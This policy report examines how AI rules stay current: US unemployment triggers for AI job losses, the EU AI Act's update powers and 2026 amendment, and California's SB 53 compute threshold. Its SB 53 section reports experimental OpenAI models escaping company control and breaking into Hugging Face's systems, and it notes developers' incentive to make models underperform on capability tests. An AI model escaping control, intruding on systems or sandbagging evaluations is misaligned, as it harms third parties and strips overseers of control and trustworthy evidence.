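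Anthropic's middle tier would take effect very late if used as a literal trigger. Since 1948, national unemployment has reached 10% only in 1982–83, in October 2009 and for four months in 2020. Congress passed its 2008 extension when the rate was below 6%, more than a year before it reached 10%. The top tier is also vague. The highest monthly rate since 1948 is 14.8%, but unemployment in 1933 was about 25%, and conditions could worsen a great deal between those two rates. Anthropic means the tiers as scenarios to plan for, and it does recommend reforming the Extended Benefits triggers. For that reform to be working by the time unemployment reaches 10%, Congress would need to pass it while unemployment is still low.

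Longer benefits suit a temporary shock, because people can wait for jobs to come back. If AI permanently reduced the demand for human labour, they might wait for years. In its framework, Anthropic suggests that payments should then gradually move towards a common minimum instead of tracking each person's old salary. At the 10% level, it would also support regulations to slow the replacement of workers, as long as they applied to every firm. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, likewise argues that sweeping job losses would require policies besides unemployment insurance.

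Although Casar's tax is aimed at AI, a banking crisis would raise it too. His supporters may not mind, since the public jobs would be just as welcome, but AI companies would pay more tax because of a recession they hadn't caused.

In October 2026, Wyden released a successor to the 2025 bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes an addition called Transition Wages, which would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. The sponsors were all Democrats, then in the minority. Axios, in *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), judged that ideas like OpenAI's would become viable only if disruption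 were bad enough to scramble American political coalitions, which is the kind of moment people draft off-the-shelf proposals for.

### Telling AI job losses from other job losses

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that workforce policy can respond to displacement once it shows up in the labour market, whereas safety measures should follow what AI models can do. This is sensible, because a government can compensate people after they lose their jobs. But it has to detect the displacement first, and nearly every plan above uses general unemployment, which doesn't show whether AI caused the job losses.

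A firm that cuts 500 jobs after adopting AI may also have lost customers or hired too many people two years earlier. Its managers may not know how many of the cuts AI caused, and they have reasons to slant their answer. Investors may prefer automation to weak sales as an explanation, while the public may not. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts that American employers blamed on AI in 2025, out of 1.2 million announced cuts. In March 2025, New York State added a box about automation to the form that employers file before large layoffs, but no employer ticked it in the first few months.

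The United States has already tried making support depend on the cause of a job loss. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether imports or offshoring had contributed to their layoffs. The programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in 2022. In a paper summarised in Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick want Congress to expand help for all jobless workers, including those who can't prove that they lost their jobs to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours support for people who lose a job "for any reason". This is probably the better approach for income support. It costs more, but officials don't have to determine whether AI caused each job loss, which they mostly can't do.

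The headline unemployment rate would also miss many job losses from AI. A monthly change smaller than about 0.2 percentage points could be sampling error, and 0.2% of the American labour force is roughly 340,000 people. All the job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 come to about 0.03% of the labour force.

Using payroll data from ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. They allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but that doesn't prove AI was the cause. If the finding is right, unemployment insurance would miss many of those affected, because a graduate who never gets a first job has no earnings record and can't claim. The 2025 Senate bill would pay such people $250 a week for up to 26 weeks.

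Other data programmes mostly track the use of AI. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use it, and Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people give Claude, but neither counts lost jobs. Anthropic wants AI developers and other firms to report on workforce effects, and wants a small government unit to watch for early signs of them. A bipartisan pair of senators was also pressing for better data in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Experts quoted in the article thought AI might mainly change the tasks people do at work, a change that no unemployment trigger would detect.

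Extended benefits can tolerate some delay in the data because they start only after regular benefits run out. If national unemployment jumped from 4.5% to 7% in January and stayed there, the three-month average would be 5.3% in January, 6.2% in February and 7% in March. The government publishes each figure early in the following month, so a 5.5% trigger would activate in March and a 6.5% trigger in April. Someone who lost a job in January and had 26 weeks of regular benefits would still be collecting them in both months. The delay would matter more for wage insurance, which has to be available when a person is deciding whether to take a worse job.

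Paying the benefits may take longer than measuring the need for them. Anthropic points out that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to carry out the emergency extensions during the pandemic.

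## The EU AI Act: powers to update, and the 2026 amendment

American unemployment benefits can adjust by formula because government offices already publish the figures the formula needs. The EU's AI Act has few such figures, so it lets the European Commission change certain lists and numbers, and requires the Commission to check regularly whether they still fit. By late 2026 the Commission had hardly used the strongest of these powers. The biggest changes came from a full legislative amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some rules and added a ban.

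### Ways to change the Act without a new law

The Commission's strongest tool is the delegated act, which lets it amend non-essential parts of a law. *Article 97*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before adopting one. The act then takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

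The Act also relies on reviews, codes, guidelines and technical standards.

| Device | Who acts | Time needed | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on high-risk uses | Commission, subject to objection | Drafting, then usually 3 to 6 months | First review, in May 2026, proposed no changes |
| Delegated act on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | Commission, subject to objection | Drafting, then usually 3 to 6 months | Number unchanged in the July 2026 text |
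| Review of high-risk uses and bans | Commission | Due yearly | One report, in May 2026 |
| Code of practice | Outside experts, companies and the Commission's AI Office | About nine months for the first | Code for general-purpose models, July 2025 |
| Guidelines | Commission | No fixed period | Several since February 2025 |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | 41 months from request to first standard | One published, in October 2026 |

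Article 7 lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services, and names particular uses in each, such as screening job applicants. The Commission can add a use that belongs to one of these areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce people's overall protection.

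The Commission can't add a ninth area this way. Companion chatbots, for example, don't obviously belong to any of the eight, so listing them would probably require a new law. *Article 112*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the areas themselves need changing.

The other important delegated power concerns general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, presumes that a model is powerful enough to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model above this threshold can still argue that it doesn't belong there. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission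 can therefore correct individual mistakes without changing the threshold.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was already at almost four times the threshold before the Act entered into force. An internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

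It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets many more developers reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold should rise if the rules are meant for the leading models. The European Commission has described systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The first part of that description favours raising the threshold. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2024 can still do so after more capable models are released, which is a reason to keep it covered. The Commission has to choose between covering only the leading models and covering every model that is dangerous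 enough, which may be one reason it has been slow to set a new threshold.

### Codes, guidelines and standards

The Commission has made more use of weaker tools, such as a code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. They published it in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties the code explains began to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

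The original Act let the Commission approve such a code through a formal legal act. The 2026 amendment removed that power, partly because codes have little legal effect. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

The Commission can issue guidelines without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, companies have good reason to follow the regulator's interpretation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists two sets from early 2025, on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system. In July 2025 the Commission added guidelines on general-purpose models. Their rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission chose that number and can revise it through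 new guidelines, whereas changing the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold requires a delegated act.

Guidelines can be late too. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain how to classify high-risk systems, but the Commission was still working on the guidelines in May.

Technical standards turn general duties into specific ones. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a standard can specify how to measure and document accuracy. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, the law presumes that it complies with the corresponding duty. Codes and guidelines don't give companies that protection. Because standards can be revised without amending the Act, they are in principle a good way to keep up with the technology. But two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have to write them by consensus among national delegations,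 which is slow.

### What the first yearly review found

The European Commission published its first review of high-risk uses and prohibited practices on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), used evidence that was about a year old. Officials examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly in the media, and 547 responses to a consultation that closed in July 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of those involved practices that the Act already banned or that might need to be banned.

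Respondents suggested several additions to the high-risk list, including AI for screening tenants, collecting debts and giving emotional support. The Commission proposed none of these but marked the uses for monitoring. Many governments had told it that changes would be premature, since the high-risk rules hadn't started to apply and there was little experience with them.

That was a sensible answer in 2025, but it will be harder to defend each time the rules are postponed. The rules on hiring and credit assessment now start in December 2027, so regulators will have little evidence from enforcing them before 2029. The first five-year term of the Commission's delegated powers ends in August 2029.

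The review found one gap in the list of prohibited practices. The Act banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in seriously harmful ways, but not software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission concluded that the existing bans didn't apply, because such software doesn't manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour, and promised further analysis. Only legislation can change the list, and Parliament and the Council had already agreed on a new ban. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Council had committed to their joint text by 13 May, a week before the review came out.

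### How late standards led to a delay

The joint text was mainly about deadlines. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the two bodies missed this deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules. A company could comply without standards, but it would have to work out for itself what the Act required and would have less assurance that regulators agreed.

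In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay. It had concluded from that year's consultations that companies and governments were struggling to put the Act into practice.

Under the Commission's proposal, the rules for the uses in Annex III would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were sufficiently available. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, would apply twelve months after that confirmation. Without it, the rules would still start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

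Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the two final dates. The Council settled on fixed dates on 13 March 2026, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, and Parliament backed similar postponements later that month. The usual argument for fixed dates is that companies can plan around them. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) gives preventing legal uncertainty as the reason for the postponement, and the trigger would have left some uncertainty. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, companies would not have known until then that the rules would start on 1 September, six months later.

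The phrase "sufficiently available" was also open to dispute. If the standards bodies had finished five of seven standards, the Commission would have had to decide whether five were enough, and companies might have challenged its decision in court. Companies also supply many of the experts who write standards, and some of these companies would have had a reason to slow the work, although the final dates limited how much they could gain from delay.

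Fixed dates also have drawbacks. The trigger could only have made the rules start earlier than the final dates, so Parliament and the Council gave companies the longest delay that the Commission's plan allowed. The rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, companies will face much the same problem as in 2026, and another postponement would need another law. By October 2026 only one standard had come out, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems.

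### What the amendment changed

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had hoped to agree by late April 2026, but that disagreements about regulated products delayed them. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission proposed it.

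| Rules | Date before the amendment | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
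| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

The sixteen-month delay for hiring and similar uses will have effects well beyond 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could buy a hiring tool launched in mid-2027 and use it for years without it having to meet the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

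Several other changes make the Act less demanding. Manufacturers of machinery will mostly follow their own industry's safety law, and the Commission must add comparable AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Organisations that provide or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, but must still take measures to help them learn. The Commission also gained a delegated power to limit some of the duties for AI in products where other EU laws protect people equally well. It must use this power by 2 August 2027, provided overall protection doesn't fall. The Act sets no similar deadline for adding a high-risk use.

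Enforcement became stronger in some respects. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The amendment tightens the Act most clearly by banning nudifiers, apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. The Commission hadn't proposed this ban. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and in some cases children. The scandal probably did more than the yearly review to put the ban on lawmakers' agenda, and Parliament and the Council added it to the amendment, which they were already considering.

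The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material, and realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person nude or in sexual activity without their explicit consent. Companies may not put an AI system intended to make such material on the EU market. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can predictably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A business that uses a lawful image generator breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited material.

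The preamble treats a developer's precautions as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that is adequate in 2026 may therefore be inadequate in 2029, even if nobody amends the law. This is a simple way to keep a rule current, but it leaves developers less sure of what they must do.

### Correction, concession or delay?

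Supporters say the old deadlines had become unworkable. The European Union's amendment gives two reasons for the delay: standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and starting on schedule would have raised costs too much. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were glad of the extra time, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

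In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which they saw as a rollback of people's rights for the benefit of industry. The timing gives this view some support, since the Commission refused a pause in July and proposed one four months later. But the standards bodies had missed their first deadline before the companies wrote their letter, and missed the second soon after, so the delay would have been hard to avoid even without lobbying.

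Late standards are a weaker explanation for the rest of the amendment. They were no reason to move machinery out of the Act's main rules, a change manufacturers had sought, or to weaken the duty to train staff. The official reasons for these changes were overlapping laws and compliance costs. Those may be good reasons, but industry gave them too, and the critics have a stronger case here.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the other side. She thinks the Act regulates too much and its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. This is largely true for hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III, where most duties are unchanged and only start later, but it is less true of machinery and not at all true of the nudifier ban.

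### Why the Commission's powers weren't enough

The Act's drafters expected the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold to go out of date, so they made both fairly easy to change. The first problem, however, was with the timetable. The start dates are set in Article 113, which the Commission has no delegated power to amend.

If standards are late, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that serve the same legal purpose. None were ready in time, and the amendment's preamble lists this as one of the reasons for the delay.

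EU treaties allow the Commission to change only the non-essential parts of a law, so a new ban clearly needs Parliament and the Council. It is less clear whether a new start date does. The Commission's proposal would have let it decide when the rules began, within limits set by lawmakers. If the Act had contained such a clause from 2024, the Commission could have postponed the rules without reopening the rest of the law. Reopening it allowed lawmakers to ban nudifiers, but also gave manufacturers a chance to win their exemption. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its dates by adjustment, without renegotiating the treaty.

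Delegated acts may not save much time when lawmakers are in a hurry. The amendment took about eight months, and a delegated act can take six months after the Commission finishes drafting it. But Parliament and the Council hurried because rules that many of them considered unworkable would otherwise have started on 2 August. Neither they nor the Commission face a similar deadline for adding a dangerous use to the high-risk list.

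## California's frontier AI law: a compute threshold under annual review

California, like the EU, uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models need special rules, but no California official can change the threshold. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the state's Department of Technology must review the threshold every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to act on them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. On 7 December 2026, a legislator introduced a bill to cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

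SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size and gave too little weight to whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. The legislature based SB 53 on that report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

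### What developers have to do

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The legal text reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has made a frontier model. Companies that train such models are "frontier developers", and they are "large frontier developers" if they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million.

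All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

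The law sets almost no safety standards of its own. Each large developer must write its own framework and follow it. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because detailed requirements can't keep up with AI. Companies can update their frameworks faster than European standards bodies can agree on new standards, but they can weaken them just as fast, and the public may not find out for a month.

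New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same compute threshold. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If California changes its threshold and the other two states don't follow, companies will face different definitions across the three states.

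### How the legislature kept the updating power

Earlier bills would have let officials change who was covered.

| Bill | Who could change the definition | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations, approved by a new state board |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Yearly regulations |
| SB 53, final version | Legislature | An ordinary bill, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |

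Under the July draft, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the 10²⁶ threshold would have applied until the Attorney General replaced it by regulation, in 2027 at the earliest. The draft limited this power to well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI. If the Attorney General found that smaller or less advanced developers also posed a serious catastrophic risk, he would have had to propose a solution to the legislature rather than add them himself.

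By September, the bill's supporters had dropped this power from the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the near-final text. They also dropped the audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Technology trade groups had opposed the bill or demanded amendments. There was a reasonable case against the Attorney General's power in particular, because the same official would have decided which companies the law covered and then sued them for breaking it.

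The factors to consider in a review, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, are almost unchanged. The Department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of interested groups. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. A new provision requires the Department to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as this fits the law's purposes.

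The Department accepted comments until 1 June 2026. If the legislature acts on the first report during 2027, the change will normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. At the six-month doubling time that LaForge and colleagues give for training compute, the largest training runs would grow about ninefold in those 19 months. The Attorney General might not have been much faster, because California regulations also need public notice, a comment period and legal review. The bigger difference is that he would not have needed a majority in both chambers to make the change.

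### How a compute threshold ages

The faster developers learn to train models more efficiently, the sooner a compute threshold goes out of date. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer can match an old 10²⁶ FLOP model using 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match the old model after two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the law doesn't cover the new model.

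Tripling is close to the best-known published estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed over 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP after two years | After three years |
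|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

The last column applies to California in late 2026, because the 10²⁶ figure comes from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The estimate measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are, and recent progress may be faster than it suggests. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a newly trained model below 10²⁵ FLOP can probably already beat larger models that are several months older. If the older model used 10²⁶ FLOP, that is a tenfold gain in efficiency in less than a year.

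In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests although its training compute was well below California's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of those numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. The reinforcement learning that turned this model into R1 added comparatively little.

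R1 also reasons at length before it answers, and SB 53 doesn't count compute used when a model runs. Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and run-time compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using programs that learned the board game Hex. A program trained with a tenth of the compute could play equally well by using about fifteen times as much compute on each move. If the same trade-off held for language models, the 1.3 × 10²⁵ in the table would become 1.3 × 10²⁴. It may not hold, since Hex is a much simpler problem. Even if it does, run-time compute would be hard to add to the definition, because customers decide much of it after release, and a developer can't know the total before training.

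Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model learns much of the large one's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. New York's original law covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 dropped that coverage and adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

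The threshold covers more models as companies buy more chips. No model on the market had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Unlike the EU's Act, SB 53 specifies that its definition must apply to models "at the frontier". That requirement would normally lead to a recommendation to raise the threshold. The December bill, AB 1, would instead lower it to 10²⁵ FLOP (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). This would cover more of the efficient models that the current law misses, along with many models that are well behind the most advanced ones.

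### Other ways to decide who is covered

The Department could recommend something other than a new number for the compute threshold. The main options differ considerably in how well they meet the criteria SB 53 lists for it to consider.

| Test | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, from the chips used and published details | Efficient models match larger ones |
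| Dangerous capabilities | No | Yes, with access to the model | New abilities need new tests |
| Cost of the training run | Roughly | Only from the company's accounts | The same ability gets cheaper |
| Company's research spending | Yes | Partly, from financial reports | Cheap but capable newcomers escape |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and some of SB 53's duties are meant to apply before release. A developer would also have a reason to make its model do badly on the tests. A sensible compromise is to use compute as a first filter and capability tests to correct its mistakes. The EU does something like this by letting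 a developer argue that a model above its compute threshold isn't dangerous enough to count.

A cost threshold is a weaker alternative to a compute threshold because companies that make their own chips could calculate the cost of a training run in two ways. They could use what the chips cost them or what a customer would pay to rent them, and the two figures may differ widely. New York's original law applied only to models that cost over $100 million in compute, a condition that the March 2026 amendments also removed.

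In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies instead of individual models. They suggest applying the rules to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. Many of the risks come from how a company works as a whole, including how it protects model weights and what it does with models it hasn't released. Regulators could examine these practices without classifying every model. Such a rule would also work better when a company replaces one huge training run with many smaller ones.

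SB 53 already uses a $500 million revenue test alongside its compute threshold, but revenue is a poor measure of technical ability. Safe Superintelligence was founded in 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. If it trained a frontier model, it would be exempt from the framework requirement until its revenue exceeded $500 million. A test based on research spending would cover a company like that, though it might still miss a lower-spending developer like DeepSeek.

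### Do scheduled reviews happen?

SB 53 is too new to have a track record, but Congress has required five-yearly reviews of air quality standards under the US Clean Air Act since 1977. The first were due by the end of 1980. The Environmental Protection Agency completed reviews of its particulate standards in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. It took even longer to change its limit on lead, which it set in 1978 and didn't change until 2008, when it cut the limit by a factor of ten.

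The 1997 and 2008 decisions both came after campaigners sued and courts set deadlines. The reviews are slow partly because agency scientists assess the whole body of health research, an independent committee criticises their work, and industry and campaigners then dispute the result. California's review of three definitions ought to be much easier to finish on time. But the Clean Air Act requires the agency that conducts a review to decide what to do about it, and lets citizens sue if the agency doesn't. In California, a court could probably order the Department of Technology to deliver a late report, but could not make the legislature vote on it.

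In a 2010 survey, *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for planned adaptation across American environmental, health and safety regulation. Their definition required regulators to commit in advance to re-examining a policy and to make a systematic effort to gather new evidence about it. Only a handful of programmes met both requirements, including the particulate standards.

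*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes producing evidence for later rules as one of SB 53's main purposes. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of incident reports, and the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. The law's weakness is that the Department of Technology reviews only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and nobody has to review whether the law's duties work.

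In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a report of any loss of control that damaged property. The final law requires one only if someone is hurt or killed, the harm reaches catastrophic scale, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law may therefore not require a developer to report a breach like this one, and the annual review can't correct that.

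Newsom dealt with the problem by executive order. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the September order to alarm over such incidents. By 18 November, a state agency advised by four outside experts had produced recommendations that went far beyond definitions. Under these recommendations, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors. AB 1 takes up several of these ideas, including independent evaluators working inside the companies. This ad hoc revision produced broader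 proposals in about two months than the scheduled review could have produced in a year.

### SB 813 and regulatory markets

Another way to keep up with AI is to let private organisations update the rules. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who served on Newsom's expert panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, then license private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes, and could change their methods without waiting for a legislature. A regulator whose clients had too many accidents would lose its licence.

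Companies may hire whichever regulator demands the least of them. Banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure results and punish lax regulators. This could work for car accidents, which are common enough to measure. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe that may happen once in decades, because until then a careless regulator could have as good a record as a careful one.

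California's version began as SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in February 2025. According to *California Senate Bill SB813*, from the bill tracker LegiPlex, private bodies would have certified AI systems under an early draft, and certification could have helped protect a developer in court through a legal presumption. This would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but it would also have made it harder for an injured person to win a case against a company that had paid for its own certificate.

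By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and a stricter one for best practice, and reviewed them at least once a year. The legislature then dropped the commission as well.

The law that Newsom signed on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) is modest. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must review its criteria "regularly", but the law sets no fixed interval. An auditor may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the standards counts as relevant evidence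 but doesn't settle the case.

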